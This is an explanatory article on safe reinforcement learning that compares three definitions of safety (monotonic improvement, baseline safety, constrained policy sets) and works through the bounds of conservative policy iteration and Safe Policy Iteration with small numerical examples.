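# Three definitions of safety in reinforcement learning: never getting worse, beating a baseline, and staying inside an allowed set of policies

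## What does a reinforcement learner do, and what can go wrong as it learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to robots, games, energy management and finance, and more recently to training language models. Errors do little harm in a simulator, but on a factory floor or a public road they can wreck a machine or injure someone. The field of safe reinforcement learning developed to address this danger.

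Researchers use "safe" for at least three guarantees: that no update makes the learner perform worse, that its performance stays above a fixed baseline, or that it only uses behaviour from an allowed set. All three are described in the same terms and address the same ways learning can go wrong.

### States, actions and rewards

A robot that learns to deliver parcels in an office building is an example of a reinforcement learner, or agent. At each time step, the robot observes a state, such as its position and battery charge, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards,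 discount factor and a distribution of starting states together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its performance is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

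J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

in the form that Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, use. This J is not normalised. If no single reward is larger than R in size, J can reach R/(1−γ), which is 100R when γ is 0.99. Some authors multiply by 1−γ to return to the scale of one reward, and the constants in their theorems change accordingly.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions of three more quantities that describe a policy. The value V_π(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s onwards under π. The action value Q_π(s,a) is that expected total when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The advantage, A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s.

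Suppose every delivery starts at a junction where the robot can take a long corridor or a ramp. By the corridor, it always delivers the parcel on the fourth step, for a reward of 10. By the ramp, it delivers the parcel on the second step for the same reward, but on one trip in ten it topples on that step instead, for a reward of −20, and the trip ends. All other rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and the ramp 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.3. A policy that takes the corridor 80 per cent of the time has J = 7.09. The corridor's advantage is +0.20 and the ramp's is −0.79, so an update that moves probability from the ramp to the corridor raises performance.

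### The learning cycle

Most algorithms repeatedly act with the current policy, estimate something from the record, and update the policy. In policy gradient methods, the policy has adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network. In the simplest version, described by Papini and colleagues, the learner runs N trips with the current policy, where N is the batch size, and estimates the gradient of J, the direction in which performance rises fastest. It then updates the parameters using θ_{k+1} = θ_k + αĝ, where ĝ is the estimated gradient and α is the step size.

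Policy iteration uses values instead. *Approximate Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2010) describes two phases. The first evaluates the current policy, and the second improves it by switching, in every state, to the action that looks best under that evaluation. Researchers call the result the greedy policy.

An online learner runs this loop in the environment, so each policy has to act there and collect the data for the next one. An offline learner produces a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as last year's deliveries under an older controller. Because it doesn't act in the environment while it learns, it does no damage there, but it also can't test a doubtful conclusion before deployment.

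### Why performance can fall

With exact values, policy iteration improves steadily until it reaches an optimal policy. Real learners have only estimates, which can be wrong when the sample is small. If the robot tries the ramp ten times, the chance that it never topples is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The ramp then appears to be worth 9 and the corridor 7.29, so a greedy update sends every parcel over the ramp, and performance drops from 7.09 to 6.3. More trials make this mistake rarer but require more trips over the ramp. Smaller updates limit the damage from any one mistake. Policy gradient methods have the same problem, and even a step along the correct gradient can reduce performance if it is too long, because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current parameters.

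Performance also suffers because the learner must explore. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε = 0.2, a robot that already prefers the corridor still takes the ramp on a tenth of its trips and topples on one trip in a hundred. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the rule may cause constant crashes when the learner controls a hovering helicopter. They add that a learner without outside knowledge cannot avoid every bad state, because it has to visit such a state before it can label it as bad.

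*Safe Policy Optimization* (Papini, 2020) distinguishes active risk, which comes from the agent's random actions, from inherent risk, which comes from chance in the environment (the ramp is slippery no matter who drives), and epistemic risk, which comes from the agent's ignorance of that environment. An agent can reduce its active risk at will by acting less randomly, but it then learns more slowly, so its epistemic risk stays high for longer.

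Policy oscillation is another failure, and it can occur even without sampling error. Most problems have too many states for a table of values, so the learner fits an approximate value function in which states share parameters. Improving the fit for some states then changes the estimates for others. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give a small example. An agent turns left or right at a fork, and each path has two stops. Without discounting, the true values of the first and second stops are 0 and 1 on the left, and 2 and 3 on the right, so turning left is worth 0 and turning right is worth 2. But the approximator uses one number for both the first stop on the left and the second on the right, and another for the remaining two stops.

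| Policy in use | True worth | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 2 | 3 | 2 | Left |

The learner alternates forever between a policy worth 2 and a policy worth 0. Its estimates are exact for every stop the current policy visits, so more data from that policy would change nothing. The errors are all in its estimates for the other stops, which the greedy update relies on. When Young and Sutton reordered the rewards, the same procedure settled permanently on the worse policy from any starting point, even though the approximator could represent the better policy and evaluate it without error.

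Bertsekas explains that the sequence of greedy policies must eventually repeat, if only by staying at one policy, because there are finitely many of them and each one determines the next. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the policies in the cycle are not guaranteed to be good, and that there is often no way to check how far they fall short of the optimum. In variants that update the policy before the evaluation is complete, the parameters may converge even while the policy keeps switching, which is called chattering.

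It is less clear how often oscillation causes poor performance in practice. The best-known suspected case is the game of Tetris. *TD Pathologies* (2010) reports that, with a standard set of 22 features, temporal-difference methods, which learn values from the gap between successive predictions, averaged a few thousand points, while random search on the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000. Bertsekas thought oscillation might be responsible, but Wagner, in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, reported experiments against that explanation. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) also considers oscillation an unlikely cause of the rapid policy changes seen in deep networks, since the networks in its experiments should have had enough capacity to fit the values well. The examples prove that greedy updates on approximate values don't guarantee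 improvement, but oscillation shouldn't be the default explanation for a falling learning curve.

*Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "policy oscillation" more loosely, to mean any drop in performance after an update, and attributes these drops to aggressive updates, sampling errors and restricted classes of policy.

### Which policies have to be safe, and who measures the danger

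If the robot learns in a simulator, it uses only the final policy around people, and the main worry is whether its good behaviour carries over to the building. Without a reliable simulator, the robot has to drive through the corridors with every policy it tries while learning. Papini and colleagues observe that if only the final policy mattered, ordinary reward maximisation would be enough, provided that the reward captures the danger. Making the intermediate policies safe requires something more, and the problem of limiting damage during learning is called safe exploration.

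Regret, the total reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start, is summed over the whole of training, so a good month can make up for a disastrous day. Papini objects that in safety-critical settings a large loss may be intolerable whatever gains follow it. This is the reason for placing a requirement on each policy separately.

Whether a high J means safe behaviour depends heavily on whether the reward captures the danger. In the robot's problem, the designer chose −20 for a topple. If the penalty had been smaller than 9, the ramp would have been the better route, and an optimal robot would have toppled on one trip in ten while scoring well on J. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that even with a collision penalty of −100, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere or if its value estimates extrapolate badly.

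The alternative is to measure danger as a separate cost and limit it. If each topple counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 0.02 per trip, any policy that takes the ramp more than one time in five is ruled out, however large the reward for speed. A decision problem with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process, which Gu and colleagues describe as the usual model for safe reinforcement learning. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and a robot that meets it can still topple once in fifty trips on average. Including danger in the reward removes the need for a separate cost and is easier to analyse, but Papini, who takes this approach, concedes that assuming the reward captures danger may be too strong for most real applications.

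### Measuring change and stating confidence

Several guarantees depend on how far a new policy π′ has moved from the old policy π. In a given state, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, ½ Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|, and runs from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ_a π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π′(a|s)]. It is zero when the policies agree, has no upper limit, and can change when the two policies are swapped. If the robot goes from an 80/20 split between corridor and ramp to 50/50, the total variation is 0.3 and the KL divergence is 0.19, or 0.22 in the other direction. The square of the total variation is never more than half the KL divergence, so a limit on KL also limits total variation. Trust-region methods, which restrict how far one update may move the policy, use KL instead of total variation for practical reasons, as Papini recounts.

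The one-step importance ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) lets a learner judge the new policy from data collected under the old one. For the same change of policy, the ratio is 0.625 for the corridor and 2.5 for the ramp. Weighting the old trips by these ratios gives 0.8 × 0.625 × 7.29 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 6.3 = 6.80, which is the true value of the even split. But each of the few recorded ramp trips counts two and a half times, so the effect of any luck in those trips is multiplied by the same factor. If the old policy never took the ramp, the data contain no information about it.

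Because data are random, most guarantees hold only with probability 1−δ, where δ is an accepted chance of failure. For a performance floor J₀, the guarantee is Pr[J(π′) ≥ J₀] ≥ 1−δ. The probability is taken over the data the learner might have collected and any random choices inside the algorithm. With δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty repetitions of the whole procedure would, on average, produce a policy below the floor. The guarantee applies to average performance, so a single trip can still end at the foot of the ramp. It also weakens as updates accumulate, and over twenty updates, each with δ = 0.01, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as 0.2.

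### An overloaded word

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning broadly, as learning to maximise expected return when reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both. Their classification of the methods, the first to be widely used in the field, has two branches.

One branch changes what the learner optimises. The learner may maximise the worst outcome instead of the average, penalise risk (for instance, the variance of the return), or maximise return within a set of allowable policies. In an example the survey borrows, maximising the worst outcome means choosing a policy that always returns 310 over one that averages 311 but can return 44, with the same small discounted term added to each figure. The other branch leaves the objective alone and changes how the learner explores, using prior knowledge, demonstrations, a teacher's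 advice or a measure of risk.

According to the survey, a typical way to define the allowable set of policies is to require a minimum expected return, which suits cases where a reasonably good policy already exists. The survey therefore puts minimum performance requirements in the same category as limits on other quantities, and it has no separate category for monotonic improvement.

Later authors have given the word "safety" more meanings. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "heavily overloaded" and find it used to mean performing consistently, obeying constraints, having the right objective and accepting human intervention. Bista lists seven notions of safety, each with its own methods, and says that treating them as one is a common mistake. In *SafeAdapt* (2026), a policy is safe if it picks a safe action in every safety-critical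 state, meaning every state that offers at least one unsafe action. A robot that always takes the ramp is unsafe by this definition, even if the penalty for toppling is so small that the ramp earns the highest reward.

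## What does each definition demand, and does one imply another?

A learner that keeps updating its policy produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂, …, and each definition of safety is a condition on that sequence. J is again the expected total discounted reward, or return, without normalisation, and k counts the updates.

### The three conditions

Monotonic improvement is the condition

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) for every k.

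The inequality allows equality, so a learner that never changes its policy satisfies it. A learner that works from samples cannot be certain that the inequality holds, so Papini also gives a version in which it holds with probability at least 1−δ, given the current policy.

Baseline safety compares each policy with a fixed, trusted policy π_b. In its strict form it is J(π_k) ≥ J(π_b) for every k. With slack ζ and failure probability δ, it becomes

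Pr[J(π_k) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) uses this form for an offline learner. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) leaves out the slack and calls a policy safe if it is guaranteed to improve on the baseline.

The third definition replaces the floor on return with a limit on cost. If J_C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy and d is the limit, the allowed set is

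Π_C = {π : J_C(π) ≤ d},

and the condition is that π_k belongs to Π_C for every k. If there are several costs, a feasible policy has to respect every limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. The words "for every k" matter here. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, impose the limit on the policy used in each episode, and they point out that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure it only at the end of training.

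| | Monotonic improvement | Baseline safety | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The previous policy | A fixed, trusted policy | A fixed limit |
| Quantity measured | Return | Return | Cost |
| Moment of checking | At every update | Before a new policy goes into use | Whenever a policy acts, or only at the end of training |
| What the user supplies | Any first policy | A trusted policy | A cost signal and a limit |

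### Three learning runs

Suppose the baseline policy has a return of 10 and the cost limit is 4. Three learners each produce four policies.

| Run | Returns | Costs | Monotonic improvement | Baseline safety | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 10, 14, 12, 15 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 10, 12, 13, 15 | 3, 5, 6, 9 | Yes | Yes | No |

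Run A improves at every update, but a factory that replaced its old controller with this learner would be worse off throughout. In run B, the return drops from 14 to 12 but still exceeds the baseline by 2. Run C's return never drops and ends at the same value as run B's, but its cost exceeds the limit from the second policy onwards and finishes at more than twice the limit. Each run meets two of the conditions and breaks the third, so no two conditions together imply the third.

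The conditions can also conflict. Suppose the trusted policy has a return of 15 and a cost of 9, and the best policy within the cost limit has a return of only 13. No policy both meets the limit and matches the baseline. A learner that starts from the trusted policy must lower its return to enter the allowed set, which also violates monotonic improvement. This could easily happen if engineers tuned the trusted policy before anyone set a cost limit.

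### What follows from what

Monotonic improvement does imply baseline safety if the first policy is at least as good as the baseline. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

J(π_k) ≥ J(π_{k−1}) ≥ … ≥ J(π₀) ≥ J(π_b).

Papini and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a safe initial policy makes all the later ones safe. The initial policy must be at least as good as the baseline because improvement alone may not be enough. In run A, the first policy is worse than the baseline, and the policy is still worse after three improvements. The converse fails in run B, where every policy is at or above the baseline but one update lowers the return.

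A floor on performance defines an allowed set, the policies with J(π) ≥ J(π_b), and can be written as a cost limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the cost of each step be 1 minus its reward. The expected discounted cost of a policy is then 1/(1−γ) − J(π), so setting the limit at 1/(1−γ) − J(π_b) admits exactly the policies that perform at least as well as the baseline. In principle, an algorithm built for cost limits could therefore enforce baseline safety. In practice, a person can simply choose an ordinary cost limit but has to estimate this one from data, because it depends on J(π_b).

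A floor on the return generally cannot replace a cost limit. The third policy in run B and the second in run C both return 12, but their costs are 2 and 5. Any floor either admits both policies or excludes both, so no floor can match the cost limit. The exception is a cost that depends only on the return and falls as the return rises, as in the construction above.

Monotonic improvement is also an allowed set, but one that shrinks. After update k, the next policy must belong to

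Π_k = {π : J(π) ≥ J(π_k)}.

Because J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k), any policy that performs at least as well as π_{k+1} also performs at least as well as π_k, so every member of Π_{k+1} is a member of Π_k. In run B, a policy with a return of 12 was allowed after the first policy, which returned 10, but not after the second, which returned 14. Under baseline safety, the floor would have stayed at 10. The rising floor can leave a learner stuck at its current policy if every sequence of small updates to a better policy passes through worse ones.

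Papini puts both performance conditions into one formula by allowing update k to lower performance by at most C_k:

Pr[J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − C_k] ≥ 1 − δ, given π_k.

Setting C_k = 0 gives monotonic improvement. Setting C_k = J(π_k) − J(π₀) cancels J(π_k) and leaves J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π₀), which is baseline safety with the initial policy as the baseline. Papini describes C_k as an exploration budget, since a policy that is worse for now may collect more useful data. When run B reaches a return of 14, it has a budget of 4, and its next update uses 2 of it. In a simulated one-dimensional control task, with δ = 0.2 and 500 trajectories per update, Papini found that a learner required only to stay at or above its initial performance learned faster than one required to improve monotonically. We can't tell from one simple task how large the difference usually is, but its direction is what we would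 expect from the shrinking set.

The same chain of inequalities applies to costs. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, no expected cost be higher under the new policy than under the old one. This is monotonic improvement with cost in place of return. A learner that starts within its limits stays within them as long as every update meets this requirement. A learner that starts outside them may never get inside. For example, costs of 9, 8, 7 and 6 meet the requirement, though all exceed the limit of 4. Run B's costs of 1, 2, 2 and 3 violate it, though the run stays inside the allowed set. Berducci and Grosu tested their method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, starting from a random policy. Expected cost fell steadily, while the cost of an ordinary policy gradient learner with the same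 overly large step size swung widely.

### How errors add up

The proofs above assume that every inequality holds. If each update instead fails independently with probability 0.05, the chance of at least one failure in twenty updates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

This calculation does not always require independence. Papini notes that, strictly, the guarantee for an update should hold given everything that happened before it. If it does, the chance that all twenty updates succeed is at least 0.95²⁰, so the chance of at least one failure is at most about 0.64. If each guarantee holds only on average over the possible histories, it is safer to add the failure probabilities. They sum to 20 × 0.05 = 1, which gives no guarantee for the run as a whole.

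A fixed baseline doesn't prevent this accumulation. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, define a safe learner as one whose policy performs above a lower bound with probability at least 1−δ at each iteration. The user can set the bound at the performance of the initial policy or of the previous one, and δ accumulates in the same way in both cases. But if the bound is the previous policy's performance, a failed update lowers it, and every later update can succeed without regaining the lost performance. With a fixed baseline, the next policy has to meet the original bound again.

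Vignola and colleagues avoid the accumulation with a guarantee that covers all episodes at once, with probability at least 1−2δ. Their learner maintains a range of plausible models of the environment, and with probability at least 1−δ this range contains the true environment after every episode. The learner also draws a finite number of sample models at the start, enough that with probability at least 1−δ one of them is close to the truth. If both conditions hold, any policy that respects a slightly tightened cost limit in every sample model also respects the real limit in the real environment. A violation can occur only if one of the conditions fails, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with more episodes. The method requires the user to know in advance roughly how far the environment can differ from an initial model, and at least one policy must be safe in every environment that is plausible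 at the start.

Slack accumulates too, but only when the reference point moves. If each update may lose 0.01, the chain of inequalities becomes

J(π₂₀) ≥ J(π₀) − 20 × 0.01,

so twenty updates can lower performance by 0.2. From a start of 10 the floor falls to 9.8, and after a thousand such updates it would be 0. A slack of 0.01 against a fixed baseline of 10 leaves the floor at 9.99, however many updates follow.

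A learner can compensate by setting tighter limits on each update, but tightening the slack ζ takes much more data than tightening the failure probability δ. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) gives a sufficient number of observations for each action in each state, which grows with the logarithm of 1/δ and with 1/ζ². Suppose a learner treats each of twenty updates as a separate problem. To keep the total failure probability at 0.05, it needs δ = 0.0025 per update, which at most doubles the data for each. To keep the total slack at 0.01, it needs ζ = 0.0005 per update, which multiplies the data for each by 400.

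### Sets defined by behaviour and sets defined by closeness

A cost limit defines the allowed set by how its policies behave. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to write such a limit. Some cover the total cost of an episode and others the cost of each step, and some apply to an average while others must hold with certainty. The choice can change which policies are allowed. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 on nine trips out of ten and 30 on the tenth has an expected cost of 3, so it satisfies a limit of 4 on average but not a limit of 4 on every trip.

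In some cases one limit guarantees another. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A robot that averages at most 0.02 unsafe steps per trip therefore enters an unsafe state on at most 2 per cent of its trips. But a limit on the chance does not guarantee the same limit on the average. If the robot enters a danger zone on one trip in a hundred and stays there for 50 steps, the chance is 0.01 but the average is 0.5 steps per trip.

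When a limit applies to states, a state can satisfy it now and still lead to a violation later. For example, a robot travelling at full speed one step from a staircase has not fallen, but it may be unable to stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the constraint now from states where it will continue to hold under a given policy. It calls a policy "feasible" if there is at least one state from which the constraint will continue to hold. This is a weaker condition than staying within a limit from the states where the robot usually starts.

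Other allowed sets contain the policies that are close to a known one. In one algorithm that *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* describes, the learner must copy the baseline's probability for any action that the data contain too few times in a given state, and may choose freely among the rest. A softer version permits changes everywhere but limits their weighted sum in each state:

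Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s,a) measures the uncertainty about action a in state s. A change to a poorly understood action thus uses up more of the allowance. Copying the baseline has no value in itself here. It is a means to baseline safety.

A short argument shows why closeness limits the loss. Suppose the total variation distance between a policy and the baseline is at most τ in every state. Imagine running both from the same start, with the same luck in the environment. While they are in the same state, their random choices can be matched so that they take the same action with probability at least 1−τ. The chance that they have separated by step t is then at most tτ, and until they separate they collect the same rewards. If no reward is larger than R in size, adding up the discounted differences gives

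|J(π) − J(π_b)| ≤ 2τR/(1−γ)².

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, performance can change by at most 2, on a scale from −10 to 10. The bound also limits how much the learner can gain, and it does not rule out a loss of up to 2.

The same argument applies to costs, so a learner that stays close to a policy well within the cost limit stays inside the allowed set, though this doesn't hold if that policy is outside the limit. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) treats the cost limit and the distance from a baseline policy as separate constraints. When its experiments added a fixed limit on this distance to an existing constrained algorithm, the learner either broke the cost limit or earned less reward. The proposed method instead adjusts the permitted distance after each update, based on the learner's progress on reward and cost.

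*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) proves a baseline-safety bound for policies that satisfy a weighted limit like the one above and also look at least as good as the baseline in a model estimated from the data. With probability at least 1−δ, the value of such a policy is at most εV_max/(1−γ) below the baseline's in any state, where V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is a tenth of V_max. The paper needs a further assumption to prove a bound from closeness alone. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) argues that the resulting algorithms are not provably safe, although they did well in experiments.

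Trust-region methods measure closeness to the current policy instead of a fixed one, usually to achieve monotonic improvement. Distance from the starting policy can therefore accumulate over updates, just as slack does. Twenty updates that each move the policy by at most 0.01 in total variation can move it 0.2 away from where it started.

### Where authors draw the lines

Papini's dissertation calls monotonic improvement the "natural online extension" of baseline safety. An offline learner compares one new policy with one baseline, while an online learner uses its current policy as the baseline for the next. Both conditions require Pr[g(π) ≥ 0] ≥ 1−δ, where g is the difference in performance from the reference. Papini places both in the Seldonian framework, in which the designer of an algorithm guarantees its output with a stated probability. The dissertation treats constrained Markov decision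 processes separately because a constraint restricts the set of policies before learning begins.

Cohen and colleagues' definition, which offers a choice between two reference points, supports this grouping. The word "extension" could mislead, though, because an online learner can still compare every new policy with the original, fixed baseline. A moving baseline also doesn't always protect more than a fixed one, since monotonic improvement offers no protection against a poor start.

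Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) relate all three ideas in the introduction to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with offline methods that guarantee performance relative to a baseline. Alternating between this offline learning and running the improved policy leads to monotonic improvement, an idea they trace to conservative policy iteration, an early algorithm that mixes each new policy with the old one. They treat constraints, which may have no direct connection with performance, as a related problem, and they call this problem "safety". Their own algorithms compare accumulated reward with that of a fixed baseline, so a poor policy may be acceptable if earlier ones did well enough.

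The broad definition from García and Fernández does not separate performance from constraints, so Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez classify it under both. Berducci and Grosu instead distinguish the safety of a trained policy from the safety of the algorithm that trains it. A cost limit can be checked for a single policy, whatever method produced it, while a failure probability describes the whole training procedure rather than any one policy it produces. Papini would use constraints to exclude behaviour already known to be unsafe, and probabilistic guarantees to limit the mistakes a learner makes with finite data.

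## How can an algorithm guarantee that no update makes it worse?

A learner that must never get worse has to judge each new policy before running it. It usually computes a lower bound on the change in performance, using data from the current policy, and updates only when the bound is positive. Most algorithms of this kind descend from one that Kakade and Langford (2002) proposed in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply all values by 1−γ, so that when rewards lie between 0 and R, performance does too. J, V, Q and A are on this normalised scale below unless the text says otherwise, so the action value is Q_π(s,a) = (1−γ)r(s,a) + γE[V_π(s′)].

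### How much a greedy update can lose

Suppose a learner's estimate of its current policy's value is wrong by at most ε in any state. It then switches, in every state, to the action that looks best one step ahead. A standard bound, which Kakade and Langford quote, limits the damage from this greedy policy π′:

V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) − 2γε/(1−γ) for every state s.

The factor of 2 comes from two errors that can combine. The estimate may be ε too high for the state that the new action leads to and ε too low for the state that the old action leads to. Both errors concern the next state, so each is discounted once, and a single bad choice lowers the return by at most 2γε. The policy may repeat the mistake at every later step, so the total loss can reach 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the penalty in the bound.

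With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 18 times the error, and with γ = 0.99 it is 198 times. If R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound permits a fall from the best possible performance to the worst once the error reaches 0.056. The bound also depends on the largest error in any state, including states the current policy never visits. In Young and Sutton's fork example, the greedy updates failed even though the estimates were exact at every stop on the current path.

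### The performance difference lemma

A better guarantee starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies, now known as the performance difference lemma:

J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[A_π(s₀,a₀) + γA_π(s₁,a₁) + γ²A_π(s₂,a₂) + …].

The advantages are those of the old policy π, but the expectation is over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows the new policy π′.

The proof starts by writing V_π(s₀) as the sum over t of γᵗ[V_π(s_t) − γV_π(s_{t+1})], which holds for any sequence of states because the later values cancel. Subtracting this sum from the total reward that π′ collects leaves the sum of γᵗ[(1−γ)r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t)]. Given the state and action at time t, the expected value of the bracket is Q_π(s_t,a_t) − V_π(s_t), which is the advantage.

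We can check this with the delivery robot on the unnormalised scale, where the formula has the same form. When the robot goes from an 80/20 split between corridor and ramp to an even split, its expected advantage is 0.5 × 0.198 − 0.5 × 0.792 = −0.297, which equals the change in performance from 7.092 to 6.795.

That case is easy because the robot makes only one choice per trip. When it makes many, its early choices determine where it makes the later ones. The lemma requires an average over the states the new policy will visit, but the learner's data come from the states the old policy visited.

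Suppose a robot can work in two depots, with γ = 0.9 and R = 1. Under the old policy, it stays in depot A and earns 0.8 per step. The same policy would earn 1 per step in depot B, but the robot never goes there. The new policy moves the robot from A to B and then leaves it idle there forever, so it earns nothing during or after the move. In A, the move has an action value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so its advantage is +0.1. In B, standing idle has an advantage of −0.1. Data from the old policy contain only the +0.1, which is calculated as if the robot will follow the old policy once it reaches B. The lemma gives the true change, 0.1 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.8, so performance falls from 0.8 to 0.

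### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, avoids this collapse by moving only a small part of the way to the new policy. It forms the mixture

π_new(a|s) = (1−α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s),

where α is between 0 and 1. To decide whether π′ is worth moving towards, it uses the policy advantage 𝔸. This is the average advantage of the actions that π′ would choose, taken over the states that the old policy visits, with later visits discounted. The learner can estimate 𝔸 without ever running π′.

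For small α, performance changes by about α𝔸/(1−γ), so a positive 𝔸 means that some small step must help. The main theorem covers steps of any size:

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (α/(1−γ)) × [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))].

Here ε no longer means the value error. It is the largest expected advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring the sign.

Under the mixed policy, the agent acts according to π′ with probability α at each step. The proof considers when it first does so. Until then, the agent is in exactly the states that the old policy would visit, so 𝔸 correctly gives the average advantage of π′. Afterward, it may be in different states, and the expected advantage could be lower by as much as 2ε. The chance that the agent has followed π′ at least once before step t is 1 − (1−α)ᵗ. For small α, the gain is therefore proportional to α and the penalty to α², so the gain exceeds the penalty if α is small enough.

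Since no advantage exceeds R in size, the learner can replace ε with R and choose the α that maximises a slightly looser version of the bound. The result is

α = (1−γ)𝔸/4R, with a guaranteed gain of 𝔸²/8R.

In the depot example, 𝔸 and ε are both 0.1, so the safe step is 0.1 × 0.1/4 = 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.01/8 = 0.00125. For a full step, with α = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 0.8, which is exactly what the robot loses. Kakade and Langford state that a two-state example can show that their bound is tight for every α. The two depots are such an example, so a learner that knew only 𝔸 and ε could not safely assume a better bound.

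The full algorithm also has to deal with estimates. The user sets an accuracy κ and a failure probability δ, and the learner repeats four steps:

1. It obtains a candidate π′ whose policy advantage is within κ of the best available.
2. It estimates 𝔸 to within κ/3 from fresh trajectories.
3. If the estimate is below 2κ/3, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it subtracts κ/3 from the estimate, computes α from the result and updates the policy.

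With probability at least 1−δ, every update improves performance by at least κ²/72R and, because performance cannot exceed R, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/κ² rounds. The candidate can come from an ordinary fitted value function whose errors only need to be small on average over the visited states. This condition is much weaker than the greedy bound's, which limits the worst error anywhere.

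This guarantee applies to performance measured from a "restart distribution" μ, a spread of starting states that the designer chooses. The learner must be able to begin trajectories from μ, which is easy in a simulator but may mean carrying a physical robot around a building. Kakade and Langford concede that an update cannot always improve performance both from μ and from the states where the agent actually starts. A robot could therefore get better on average over all the rooms in a building while getting worse on its usual route.

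### Larger steps with the same guarantee

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) introduced an algorithm with larger safe steps in *Safe Policy Iteration*, and Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) extended it in a journal paper with the same main title. Conservative policy iteration assumes that the two policies differ completely and that advantages are as large as they could possibly be. Safe Policy Iteration uses the actual figures:

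J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α𝔸/(1−γ) − α²γDS/(2(1−γ)²).

D is the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities of π′ and π, averaged over the states that π visits. It ranges from 0 to 2. S is the difference between the highest and lowest expected advantages of π′ across states. The best step is α = (1−γ)𝔸/(γDS), capped at 1. If α is below 1, the guaranteed gain is 𝔸²/(2γDS).

In the depot example, D = 2 and S = 0.2. The safe step rises from 0.0025 to 0.028 and the guaranteed gain from 0.00125 to 0.0139. Because the example is so small, the actual effect of any step can be calculated:

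| Step α | Why this step | Actual change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | Conservative policy iteration | +0.0024 |
| 0.028 | Safe Policy Iteration | +0.0167 |
| 0.046 | Best possible mixture | +0.0191 |
| 0.111 | Break-even point | 0 |
| 1 | Full step to the new policy | −0.8 |

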